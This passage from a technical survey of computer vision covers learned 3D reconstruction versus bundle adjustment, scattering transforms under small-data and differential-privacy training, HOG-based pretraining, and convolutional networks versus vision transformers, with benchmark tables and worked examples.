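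The first experiments used probes, small networks that predict the fundamental matrix F from the numbers inside one layer of a model. The probes recovered F from all three models, although none of the models had trained on it. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the probes' error fell sharply around layers 12 to 14, about halfway through the network. In DUSt3R, which has a different layout, the probes could already recover F from the first layers that compare the two photographs.

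A probe shows that the information is there, but not how it arose or whether the network uses it. Bratulić and colleagues therefore examined the attention layers. For each patch in one photograph, they checked whether the patch that received the most attention in the other photograph showed the same part of the object. In VGGT, several attention heads (units that each compute their own attention pattern) gave the most attention to the correct patches in roughly layers 10 to 16, starting just before F became easy to recover. Earlier layers matched parts of the same kind, such as one chair leg with any other chair leg.

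Switching off these heads made the camera estimates much worse. In VGGT, disabling four heads in a single layer did substantial damage, while disabling random heads in early or late layers had little effect. The networks thus seem to have learned their own version of COLMAP's first stages, matching points and then relating the cameras to each other. Bratulić and colleagues caution that the same heads may also do something else that matters. The experiment used computer-generated images of single objects because it required knowing the correct match for every patch.

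VGGT also uses learned knowledge of typical objects. When Bratulić and colleagues covered parts of one photograph with white patches, about half the attention heads that had matched those parts still pointed to the right place. VGGT's estimate of the geometry hardly changed, while geometry calculated from SIFT or SuperGlue matches became clearly worse. VGGT had in effect filled in what the patches hid. This helps when the result is right, but a surveyor may prefer a gap to an invented wall. In scenes of identical objects arranged in a circle, VGGT could use uneven lighting to tell the views apart, but under even lighting it failed just like the classical methods because nothing in the photographs distinguished the views.

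In *BlazeVGGT*, Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar progression in VGGT's camera tokens. In early layers, the tokens show which photographs come from nearby places. They start to reflect how all the cameras are arranged relative to each other only from about the middle of the network, and they capture directions more precisely than positions. This may be one reason why VGGT's camera estimates are roughly right but can still be improved by bundle adjustment.

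### More photographs, and what they do to each method

In May 2026, Pan and colleagues compared the two approaches on five collections of photographs. Some results favour the classical approach and others the network, although one of the team, Schönberger, co-wrote COLMAP and might be suspected of preferring the classical approach. The classical program was GLOMAP with SIFT. The network was π³, a successor to VGGT that treats no photograph as the reference. It did best on ETH3D among the networks they tried. They also tested GLUEMAP, their own combination of the two approaches.

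| Photographs | Score | SIFT | π³ | π³ with bundle adjustment | GLUEMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH3D, high-resolution scenes | AUC@1 | 45.6 | 13.2 | 30.6 | 53.0 |
| Tourist photographs, sets of 5 | AUC@3 | 39.6 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 |
| Tourist photographs, full sets | AUC@3 | 76.9 | 35.2 | 45.8 | 73.0 |
| Single objects, sets of 10 | AUC@3 | 25.8 | 48.2 | 55.3 | 54.8 |
| Several rooms, very little overlap | AUC@5 | 4.4 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 54.9 |

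The difference is clearest on the tourist photographs. Going from five photographs to the full set nearly doubled the SIFT pipeline's score but lowered π³'s by about a quarter. In bundle adjustment, each extra photograph adds more equations for the same points, so errors tend to cancel out. In a transformer, every photograph exchanges information with every other, and Pan and colleagues suggest that irrelevant photographs make the relevant ones harder to pick out. Yao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they limited each photograph in VGGT to information from a small, varied selection of the others, the network ran 13 times faster on 2,000 photographs and the error of its 3D points fell from 0.41 to 0.32.

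GLUEMAP runs π³ only on small groups of related photographs. It joins the groups with classical equations and finishes with bundle adjustment, using SIFT points and extra points from the network's depth maps. On three collections of 6,500 to 9,300 phone photographs, π³ alone ran out of memory. GLUEMAP reached an average AUC@10 of 59.1, against 12.4 for the SIFT pipeline and 30.1 for the same pipeline with learned features and matching.

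Methods for long videos also combine a trained network with geometric optimisation. *VGGT-Bridge* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports that VGGT reconstructs later frames at a gradually shrinking scale. Existing systems cut a long drive into overlapping pieces, run VGGT on each and join them by geometric optimisation, but the shrinking still adds up from piece to piece. Choi and colleagues added links between distant pieces, some with the frames in reverse order so that the shrinking works in the opposite direction. On a standard set of driving videos, the average position error fell from 31.5 to 22.6 metres.

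### Does bundle adjustment still help?

Bundle adjustment still helps the newest networks in most tests, particularly when the cameras have to be very accurate. On ETH3D, it more than doubled the AUC@1 of π³, from 13.2 to 30.6. This was still well below the SIFT pipeline's score, so refinement did not fully make up for a less precise start. *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (2026) reached a similar result by using the estimated cameras to generate new views of a scene. Bundle adjustment improved the views generated with cameras from VGGT and from Fast3R, another network, but both stayed behind COLMAP because their initial cameras were too inaccurate.

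Bundle adjustment helps least where the photographs barely overlap or the first reconstruction is badly wrong. In Pan and colleagues' test with several rooms, π³ sometimes put different rooms in the same place. Even on the photo sets with the most overlap, bundle adjustment then lowered π³'s AUC@5 from 15.5 to 12.5.

It can also make accurate camera poses worse. *Triangulation-Free Bundle Adjustment with Graduated Non-Convexity for Camera Pose Refinement* (2026) tests this on 15 rooms filmed with an iPhone, which estimates its own position from motion sensors and video. Triangulating the points with COLMAP and then running bundle adjustment made the poses less accurate in all 15 rooms, and the average error rose from 0.55 to 0.74 degrees. According to the paper, triangulation builds the phone's small errors into the 3D points before the adjustment starts. Its proposed method still uses the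 reprojection error but does not triangulate the points.

Both approaches can fail on difficult video. On *ORBIT++* (2026), a benchmark made from 360-degree video, a version of VGGT for long sequences had a slightly lower average position error than COLMAP, which failed completely on some clips. But the VGGT version failed the strictest accuracy standard 94.7% of the time.

Chui and colleagues tried to train a network, DeepBA, to do bundle adjustment. It has only about 2 million weights and takes matches from any matching program. It starts every scene from the same crude guess, with all the cameras in one place. In each of 100 rounds, the program uses the pinhole formula to calculate how badly the current cameras and depths fit the matches, and the network turns these errors into corrections. Training replaces the rule for correcting the estimate, but the equation that measures the error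 is the same as in COLMAP.

With 292 photographs and the same matches, DeepBA took 56 seconds and COLMAP took 988. DeepBA was much less precise on difficult scenes. On ETH3D, it found the direction from one camera to another to within 3 degrees for 18% of camera pairs, against 69% for COLMAP. On photographs of single objects, DeepBA scored slightly higher than COLMAP, with an AUC@30 of 78.6 against 77.0, and running ordinary bundle adjustment on its result raised the score to 84.6.

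## Fixed features when labels are few or training data must stay private

AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, and VGGT from 17 collections of scenes. A hospital may have only a few hundred labelled X-rays, or it may have thousands but must ensure that nobody can recover them from the trained network. Fixed features help in both situations because they need no training data. In most tests, their advantage disappears with more data, a looser privacy guarantee or a network already trained on public images.

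### The scattering transform

Most of these experiments use the scattering transform, which Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, describe as a convolutional network with predefined filters. The filters are wavelets, short waves that fade to nothing at the edges, in several sizes and at several angles. The transform convolves the image with a wavelet, takes the absolute value of every response, and averages the result over a window. To recover detail that the averaging loses, it also applies a second wavelet to the absolute values, takes absolute values again, and averages those. For two wavelets ψ₁ and ψ₂, an averaging window φ and an image x, the second round gives

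S = | |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂ | ∗ φ,

where ∗ stands for convolution.

A wavelet's values add up to zero, so without the absolute value, the positive and negative responses would cancel in the average. The table shows this using the filter (−1, +1) instead of a wavelet, and sums instead of averages.

| Step | Two dim dots | Sum | One bright dot | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0 0 4 0 4 0 0 0 | 8 | 0 0 8 0 0 0 0 0 | 8 |
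| Filter | 0 4 −4 4 −4 0 0 | 0 | 0 8 −8 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Absolute value | 0 4 4 4 4 0 0 | 16 | 0 8 8 0 0 0 0 | 16 |
| Filter again, absolute value | 4 0 0 0 4 0 | 8 | 8 0 8 0 0 0 | 16 |

Only the second round tells the two patterns apart. Moving either pattern one place to the right would leave all its sums unchanged.

Bruna and Mallat point out that, for suitable wavelets, the first round is equivalent to SIFT's histograms of gradient directions. Scattering therefore amounts to something like SIFT with a second fixed layer. With two sizes and eight angles, it produces 81 numbers per colour channel at each position: one plain average, 16 from the first round and 64 from the second. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 8 by 8 such positions, giving 15,552 numbers in all.

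### What the mathematics guarantees

The output hardly changes if the image shifts by much less than the width of the averaging window. *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (2015) explains that this invariance becomes exact only as the window grows without limit. A larger window also discards more information about position.

The second guarantee concerns bending and stretching. Let τ be the distance and direction that each pixel moves, and Φ the list of features. Bruna and Mallat require that

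‖Φ(deformed image) − Φ(image)‖ ≤ C · ‖image‖ · (largest gradient of τ),

where C is a constant. The gradient of τ measures how differently neighbouring pixels move. If an image stretches by 2%, a pixel 100 places from the centre moves by two places, but neighbours move almost equally and the gradient is only 0.02. The features can then change by at most 0.02 · C · ‖image‖. Mallat proved a bound of this kind for scattering, for images in which the gradient is at most a quarter. The older Fourier transform, which splits an image into endless waves, can also ignore shifts, but a slight stretch may change its fine detail completely.

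Bruna and Mallat wanted to limit how much the representation changes when an image is deformed, rather than make it fully invariant, because bending a handwritten 1 far enough turns it into a 7. Like SIFT, scattering does not represent categories, so a classifier still has to learn them.

### Replacing a network's first layers

In *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) trained networks on top of fixed scattering features, using the full ImageNet contest data. This was close to an experiment that Krizhevsky and colleagues never ran, testing AlexNet with fixed filters in its first layers and trained ones after them.

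| System | Top-5 error, one crop per image |
|---|---|
| Fisher vectors with a linear classifier | 25.7% |
| Scattering with six trained layers | 20.4% |
| AlexNet | 19.9% |
| Scattering with a 10-layer ResNet | 11.4% |
| ResNet with 18 layers, all trained | 11.1% |

So trained first layers were not essential for AlexNet's accuracy, or even for accuracy well beyond it. The important difference was that the Fisher vector systems lacked trained later layers. The comparison with AlexNet slightly favors scattering, because Oyallon and colleagues had five more years of training methods available. The comparison with the 18-layer ResNet is fairer, because they trained the hybrid and the ResNet with the same settings. Even with its first layers fixed, the hybrid had more trained weights than the ResNet, 12.8 million compared with 11.7 million.

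### A few hundred labelled images

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. Oyallon and colleagues trained on small samples of it. *Parametric Scattering Networks* (Gauthier, Thérien and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test and added a version with partly trained wavelets. Each wavelet kept its basic form, but training adjusted its width, angle, frequency and elongation, which makes 64 trained numbers for 16 wavelets. In every case, a deeper trained network followed the wavelets.

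| Labelled images | Fixed wavelets (2017) | All layers trained (2017) | Fixed wavelets (2021) | Wavelets tuned (2021) | All layers trained (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.9% | 34.7% | 43.2% | 43.6% | 38.8% |
| 500 | 54.7% | 46.5% | 61.7% | 63.1% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | 62.0% | 60.0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 71.4% |
| 50,000 | 93.1% | 95.7% | 92.3% | 93.6% | 96.8% |

With 500 training images, fixed wavelets were eight points ahead of the fully trained network in 2017 but one point behind it in 2021. The network had improved by more than 16 points, probably in large part because Gauthier and colleagues used stronger data augmentation. The number of images below which fixed features do better therefore depends on how well people train the network.

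Gauthier and colleagues also let training change every pixel of the wavelets. With 500 images, accuracy fell to 54.1%, compared with 61.7% for the fixed wavelets. That was enough data to adjust 64 numbers, but too little to learn every pixel of the filters.

On other kinds of image, scattering kept its lead with larger training sets. With 1,000 chest X-rays, the network with tuned wavelets recognised COVID-19 with 93.7% accuracy, against 88.8% for the fully trained design from the table and 90.9% for a ResNet-50. On photographs of materials, with 1,188 training images, fixed wavelets reached 68.8% and the fully trained network 51.2%. *Efficient Convolutional Network Learning using Parametric Log based Dual-Tree Wavelet ScatterNet* (2017) reports that another family of wavelets similarly lowered the error on small datasets but made little difference on larger ones.

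In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) set a network's initial weights so that it computes the scattering transform exactly. They then train the filters, with an optional penalty for moving away from the initial values. They tested this on textures, materials and satellite images. With very little training data, the network did better than the fixed transform, the same network with random initial weights, and a competing method that keeps the wavelets fixed and trains extra layers between them. On the images least like textures, the competing method overtook it as the training data increased.

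Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared their networks with a network pre-trained on a large public collection, which is what most people with 500 labelled images would use. Their results show that wavelets are a better starting point than random weights, but not that they are the best choice for a small dataset.

### Training with a privacy guarantee

Attackers can sometimes reconstruct training images from a trained network, or work out whether a particular person's image was among them. Differential privacy limits this risk by making sure that no single image has much influence on the outcome of training. For any two training sets that differ in one image, and any set of possible outcomes, it requires that

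P(outcome with one set) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome with the other) + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 1, adding one patient's X-ray can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. At ε = 3 the limit is 20 times, and at ε = 8 it is almost 3,000 times.

The usual training method is DP-SGD. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) describes its steps. The program computes a separate gradient for each image, a vector with one number per trained parameter. If the vector's Euclidean length exceeds a limit C, the program scales it down to length C, much as SIFT normalises its descriptors. The program then adds up these clipped gradients over a batch of B images, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum, and divides by B. Every step uses up part of the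 privacy budget, which limits the number of training steps.

For p parameters, the squared length of the noise is the sum of p squares, each about (σC/B)² on average. The length of the noise is therefore about

√p · σC / B.

Suppose that σ = 2, C = 1 and B = 4,000. With a million parameters, the noise has a length of 1,000 × 2/4,000 = 0.5. With 10,000 parameters, 100 times fewer, it is 0.05, or 10 times less. The average of the clipped gradients can never be longer than 1, however many parameters there are, so in a large network the noise can easily drown it out. (De and colleagues write that the noise grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but their own formula gives the square root.)

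Many researchers concluded that private training needed small models. Fixed features seemed a good way to keep a model small, because only the classifier on top of them has to be trained. Computing the features also adds no privacy loss, because the formula does not depend on the training data and is applied to each image separately.

### Fixed features win, but not because of the noise

In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) tested this with scattering features. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, a linear classifier trained on these features reached 67.0% accuracy, and a small convolutional network reached 69.3%. The best network trained from pixels reached 59.2%, slightly below the linear classifier's accuracy with its worst settings. Previously published networks had needed ε = 7.53 to reach 66.2%, which the linear classifier matched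 at ε = 2.6. Tramèr and Boneh concluded that private deep learning had not yet had its "AlexNet moment".

Tramèr and Boneh checked whether the scattering models did better because they had fewer parameters and so less noise, and found that this was not the reason. On handwritten digits, the linear classifier had more parameters (40,000) than the network it beat (26,000). On CIFAR-10 the classifier was smaller, with 155,000 parameters against the network's 551,000, but cutting the network to 168,000 hardly changed its accuracy.

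Learning speed, rather than the square-root formula, accounts for these results, although the formula is correct. Private training works best with small steps, because the noise averages out over many of them. Tramèr and Boneh found that the best step size was about a tenth of the best size without noise. At that step size, adding the noise made little difference to any of the models, but those with scattering features improved much faster with or without it, so they got further before the privacy budget ran out.

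Tramèr and Boneh also found that a network trained from pixels needed about ten times as much private data to overtake the fixed features, and a hospital can rarely collect that much. The alternative was to learn the features from public images. A linear classifier on features learned from unlabeled ImageNet images reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, far above any result with scattering.

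### The reply from larger networks

De and colleagues showed that large networks could be trained privately. With five changes, they raised a 40-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images from 50.8% to 79.7% at ε = 8. The largest gain, 15.5 points, came from restoring a normalisation step that ordinary networks rely on, in a form that treats each image separately. Averaging the gradients of 16 altered copies of each image before clipping added 7.2 points. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the 16 copies together still count as one image.

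| ε | Scattering (Tramèr and Boneh) | Trained from pixels (De and colleagues) | Pre-trained on ImageNet (De and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 56.8% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 65.9% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 70.7% | – |
| 4 | – | 73.5% | 96.1% |
| 8 | – | 81.4% | 96.7% |

Scattering kept a small lead under the strictest privacy guarantees. Loosening the guarantees could improve its accuracy only a little, since a linear classifier on scattering features reaches only about 71% even without privacy. A larger network can keep improving as looser guarantees reduce the noise added in training.

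In July 2026, *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* still used the results of De and colleagues as the best DP-SGD results for training from scratch on CIFAR-10. The paper's own method protects privacy less than DP-SGD does, because it hides the training images but not their labels.

### Medical images in 2026

CIFAR-10 contains images of everyday objects such as cars and cats, which don't need to be kept private. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues therefore compared the methods on chest X-rays and retinal photographs in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026). They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

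| System | Public training data | X-rays, ε = 1 | X-rays, ε = 8 | Retinas, ε = 1 | Retinas, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering with a small network | None | 78.2% | 79.7% | 63.7% | 67.4% |
| Wide ResNet | None | 76.9% | 78.7% | 55.5% | 57.7% |
| Wide ResNet | ImageNet | 78.5% | 82.6% | 69.3% | 80.8% |
| CLIP features with a small network | Web images with captions | 80.6% | 82.3% | 65.5% | 72.3% |

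Without public data, fixed features still scored higher, even at ε = 8, where they had lost on CIFAR-10. On X-rays, they led because of the privacy requirement. Without it, the Wide ResNet trained from scratch scored 87.3% and scattering scored 80.7%. On retinal images, scattering led even without the privacy requirement, but both systems scored far below the best published result of 95.1%.

Pre-training on public data usually helped more than using fixed features. The best private X-ray results that Mokhtari and colleagues cite are 86.3% at ε = 1 and 89.2% at ε = 8, both from models pre-trained on a larger release of ImageNet. Still, at every privacy level, a linear classifier did better on the X-rays with scattering features than with features from the Wide ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet. At ε = 3, scattering with a carefully tuned small network reached 82.2%, about the same as the best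 CLIP model they tested.

A network can also learn features without any photographs. Tang and colleagues (2023) pre-trained one on images generated by random processes, and it did better on CIFAR-10 than either scattering or the networks De and colleagues trained from scratch. Mokhtari and colleagues found that this advantage did not extend reliably to medical images. With a linear classifier on top, Tang's features did better than scattering on retinal images but worse on X-rays. The training changes that had helped on CIFAR-10 were also unreliable. For example, using several altered copies of each image usually made results on retinal images worse.

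Pre-training on public images also raises a privacy problem. In a 2022 *Position* paper, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini pointed out that photographs collected from the web may be private too, and that the privacy guarantee does not cover the people in them. They also doubted that web images would prepare a network for sensitive material that rarely appears online. The retina tests partly support this doubt. With no retinal training images, the largest CLIP model scored 50.7%, no better than guessing, but pre-training on ImageNet still gave the best results in the table once the network could also train on retinal images.

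### HOG as a training target

Learning from public images without labels requires another target for the network to predict. *Masked Feature Prediction for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2021) used HOG as the target. Its method, MaskFeat, hides random patches of an image and trains a network to predict their HOG histograms from the visible patches. The loss is the distance between the predicted and true histograms. After training, the next task uses the network's own features, without HOG.

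HOG takes little computation, whereas one alternative target, a code for each patch, requires first training a separate network to produce the codes. HOG's contrast normalisation was also essential to MaskFeat. This is probably because a network can often predict the direction of a hidden edge from its surroundings but not the strength of its contrast, and normalisation removes the need to predict that strength.

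Later methods mostly use other targets. Masked autoencoders, which appeared at about the same time as MaskFeat, predict the hidden pixels. DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025), which are unrelated to the DINO detector, train a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, including for hidden patches. Their target is therefore a learned feature that improves during training.

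## Convolution as designed structure: the challenge from vision transformers

Training sets the filter values in a convolutional network, but people decide in advance that each filter covers a small area and that the network applies it at every position. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, calls this a "hand-designed" bias and asks whether training could replace it, as it had replaced SIFT and deformable part models.

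Vision transformers, which appeared in the same year, dropped most of this structure. They were less accurate than convolutional networks after training on ImageNet alone, but overtook them after training on far larger datasets. Convolutional networks with updated designs and training then caught up. With enough data, a network can therefore do without most of convolution's structure, but there is little evidence that removing it improves accuracy.

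### Counting the weights

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 363 weights each and produces 290,400 outputs. It needs so few weights because of locality, which makes each output depend only on nearby pixels, and weight sharing, which applies the same filters across the image. The table shows how many weights the layer would need without these constraints.

| Version of AlexNet's first layer | Calculation | Weights |
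|---|---|---|
| Local and shared (convolution) | 96 × 363 | 34,848 |
| Local, with separate weights at each position | 290,400 × 363 | 105 million |
| Fully connected to all 224 × 224 × 3 inputs | 290,400 × 150,528 | 43.7 billion |

At four bytes per weight, the fully connected version would take up about 175 gigabytes. The CS231n course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, attribute the saving to an explicit assumption that the inputs are images.

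A fully connected layer can still compute anything that a convolution can. For example, a 2 by 2 filter with the weights a, b, c and d fits into an image of two rows and three columns at two positions. The equivalent fully connected layer has 12 weights:

| | Weights for the top row of pixels | Weights for the bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| First output | a b 0 | c d 0 |
| Second output | 0 a b | 0 c d |

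Convolution fixes four of the 12 weights at zero and makes the other eight share four values. A fully connected layer could in principle learn the same weights from training. The important questions are whether it does so in practice and how many examples it needs.

### Why a fully connected network needs more examples

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved that the difference can be very large. Their argument treats an image with d pixels as a point in d-dimensional space. Suppose someone rotates all the training and test points in this space in the same way. A fully connected network that starts from normally distributed random weights and learns by ordinary gradient descent will make the same predictions as before, apart from chance. Its prediction for a test image can therefore depend on that image only through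 its inner products with the training images. (To get the inner product of two images, multiply each pixel of one by the matching pixel of the other and add up the results.)

One of their examples uses pictures that are zero everywhere except at one pixel, which is either +1 or −1. The task is to name the sign. With d pixels per picture and d/2 training pictures, at least half of the pixel positions are zero in every training picture. If a test picture has its non-zero pixel at one of these positions, its inner product with every training picture is 0, whichever sign the pixel has. The network can't tell the two signs apart, so it is wrong half the time on such pictures and at least a quarter of the time overall. A convolutional network with a one-pixel filter could multiply every pixel by the same weight and add up the results, and one example would be enough to show that the weight should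 be positive.

In their main result, a network is given d numbers and must decide whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the rest. The number of examples a fully connected network needs grows at least in proportion to d², while a convolutional network needs a fixed number, however large d is. Li and colleagues also tested a similar task on small photographs, where the network had to decide whether the first colour channel was stronger than the second, and convolutional networks consistently did better.

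These tasks suit convolution unusually well, so the proof does not show how large the difference is for recognising objects. The proof also depends on the training method, because its argument about rotation does not apply to Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight. For Adam, Li and colleagues proved a smaller gap on a task resembling texture classification, where the fully connected network needs a number of examples at least proportional to d.

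### Removing the constraints during training

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, tested whether a network needs the constraints throughout training. They trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and saved copies of it along the way. They then rewrote each copy as the equivalent fully connected network, in which most weights were zero, and continued training with all the weights free to change.

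The convolutional network reached about 72% accuracy, while an ordinary fully connected network reached 57.5%. A third network reached 62.5% after starting with the layout of an untrained convolutional network and being free to change from the first step. When d'Ascoli and colleagues instead removed the convolutional constraints after about 20 passes through the training images, the network finished slightly ahead of the convolutional one. They conclude that the constraints help mainly early in training, by steering the network away from solutions that work poorly on new images.

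The freed networks stayed close to convolution. The weights outside the original filter areas never made up more than 8% of the length of the whole weight vector, compared with about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. These extra weights came to resemble silhouettes of objects. They were useless on their own but improved accuracy when combined with the filters.

The small lead over the convolutional network may be partly due to the step size, which was ten times smaller after the constraints were removed. The convolutional network's step size was never reduced in this way. However, d'Ascoli and colleagues found a similar pattern with Adam, and with AlexNet on a 100-class dataset.

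### Learning local connections

Neyshabur tested the effects of locality and weight sharing separately on CIFAR-10, using a shallow network with one convolutional layer and a deep network with eight. Both networks ended with two fully connected layers. Neyshabur first removed weight sharing from the convolutional layers, then removed locality as well.

| Version | Accuracy, shallow | Accuracy, deep |
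|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 87.1% | 89.8% |
| Local, without sharing | 85.9% | 86.1% |
| Fully connected | 78.6% | 63.6% |

Removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in the shallow network and 3.7 in the deep one. Removing locality as well lowered it by a further 7.2 and 22.5 points. Locality therefore mattered much more for accuracy, although in a layer like AlexNet's first, sharing reduces the number of weights more, by a factor of 3,025 compared with 415 for locality.

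Neyshabur then tried to make the shallow fully connected network learn locality. The training method, β-LASSO, pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, then sets it to zero if its size is below βλ, where λ is the strength of the pull. With β = 50 and λ = 0.00001, for example, any weight whose size is below 0.0005 is set to zero.

This raised accuracy from 78.6% to 85.2%, close to the 85.9% reached by the network with local connections built in. Most of each first-layer unit's surviving weights connected to pixels close together in the image, although nothing in the method favours neighbouring pixels. These pixels were often not directly adjacent, which Neyshabur attributes to adjacent pixels carrying nearly the same information.

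The method did not produce shared weights, and it required a much larger network. The fully connected network started with about 256 million weights for images of only 32 by 32 pixels, while the deep convolutional network had 1.45 million. The training also supplied some information about the layout of images. Neyshabur used data augmentation that included shifting and rotating the training images, and these operations depend on which pixels are neighbours.

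### Fully connected networks with more data

*Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) tested how far additional data could make up for the missing structure. Its networks were fully connected throughout, with a few modern additions such as normalisation. Trained on ImageNet alone, the best reached 31.7% accuracy, against 69.7% for an 18-layer ResNet. The ResNet had the advantage of full-size images, while the fully connected networks received images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

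Bachmann and colleagues then pre-trained a network with 124 million weights on 12 million labelled images. After further training on CIFAR-10, it reached 95.5% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for a ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it reached 51.5%, but only by averaging its predictions over 100 crops of each test image.

Data augmentation mattered more than the number of images. A smaller network pre-trained on the 12 million images without augmentation reached 69.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same network design reached 75.4% when trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images with augmentation, and 91.5% when pre-trained on the larger set with augmentation. Bachmann and colleagues describe augmentation as an indirect way of building in assumptions about images, and found that it made the learned features more local.

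They also found that ten times the computation is best used to train about 2.2 times as many weights on about 4.5 times as many images. Studies of transformers had found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. Fully connected networks can improve a great deal with scale, but they need a larger share of the added computation to go towards more data than transformers do.

### How a vision transformer works

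Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer to images with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer (ViT) usually cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16. A trained matrix converts each patch's 768 colour values (16 × 16 × 3) into a token, the list of numbers that represents the patch inside the network. The network adds a position code to each token and uses one extra token to collect information for the final classification.

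Each layer starts with attention. It multiplies every token by three trained matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for a token is a weighted average of the values of all the tokens, and the weight given to token j is

exp(q · kⱼ / √D) / Σ exp(q · kₘ / √D),

where D is the length of the keys and the sum covers all the tokens. Suppose there are three tokens, for which the exponentials are 8, 1 and 1. The weights are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the values are 10, 0 and 5, the output is 8 + 0 + 0.5 = 8.5. After attention, a small fully connected network processes each token separately, using the same weights for all of them.

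In a convolution, the weight connecting two places depends only on their relative position. In attention, the weight depends on what the patches contain, and even the first layer can connect opposite corners of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads in the lowest layers attended across most of the image, while others attended only to nearby patches, much as early convolutional layers use only nearby information.

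The transformer still contains a convolution, because it uses the same matrix to convert every image patch into a token. This is equivalent to applying 16 by 16 filters that move 16 pixels at a time. In the smallest of the three standard models, this step has about 590,000 weights, whereas connecting every pixel to every token would take 22.7 billion.

The position codes are less restrictive, because training sets their values. Before training, they contain no information about the image's layout. After training, neighbouring patches had similar codes, as did patches in the same row or column. To test the codes, Dosovitskiy and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to a pre-trained network's output, using five ImageNet images per class. Accuracy was 61.4% without position codes, 64.2% with ordinary ones, and 64.0% with codes designed for a two-dimensional grid. Without the codes, the network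 treats an image as an unordered bag of patches, so most of its accuracy did not depend on their arrangement. Brendel and Bethge found much the same with their BagNets.

### One million images or 300 million

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained three sizes of ViT on three collections of labelled images: ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, and Google's private JFT-300M. They then trained each network further on ImageNet and measured how often its top-ranked label was correct.

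| Pre-training images | Base (86 million weights) | Large (307 million) | Huge (632 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% | – |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| JFT-300M, 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the large transformer did worse than the base one, and transformers were a few points behind ResNets of similar size. With pre-training on JFT-300M, higher image resolution and another refinement, the large transformer reached 87.8% accuracy and the huge one 88.6%. The best ResNet pre-trained on the same images reached 87.5%. Pre-training the large transformer took 680 core-days on Google's TPU chips, compared with 9,900 for the ResNet.

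To find out how much data the transformer needed, Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained on random subsets of JFT-300M. With 9 million images, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet-50 that used similar computation, but with 90 million it did better. In a controlled comparison on the full dataset, transformers needed two to four times less computation than ResNets to reach the same accuracy. Adding convolutional layers in front of a transformer helped slightly when little computation was used, but not when much more was used. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", where inductive bias means the assumptions built into a network.

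Better training methods also improved the transformer. By 2022, other researchers had used them to train the base model to 81.8% and the large one to 82.6% on ImageNet alone, gains of about four and six points, even with lower-resolution images. These methods included stronger data augmentation, so some of the missing structure had returned as designed changes to the training images.

### Updating the convolutional network

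The ResNets in these comparisons dated from 2015, while the transformers benefited from newer designs and training methods. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these effects in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*. They modified a ResNet-50 step by step to make it more like Swin, a popular vision transformer, without adding attention.

Swin had itself taken ideas from convolutional networks. Attention compares every pair of patches, so doubling an image's width and height gives four times as many patches and 16 times as many pairs. Swin avoids this by limiting attention to small windows and reducing the resolution in stages.

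| Stage of the redesign | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original training | 76.1% |
| Trained like a transformer | 78.8% |
| Layers redistributed, and the image cut into patches at the start | 79.5% |
| Spatial filters that each cover one feature map, and more maps | 80.5% |
| Blocks rearranged, and filters enlarged to 7 by 7 | 80.6% |
| Fewer non-linear and normalisation steps | 81.5% |
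| Separate layers for reducing the resolution (ConvNeXt) | 82.0% |
| Swin of similar size | 81.3% |

The new training method accounted for 2.7 of the 5.9 points, before Liu and colleagues changed the network. They chose the later changes by their effect on ImageNet accuracy, which could favour ConvNeXt on this test. However, ConvNeXt also matched or slightly beat Swin at object detection on COCO.

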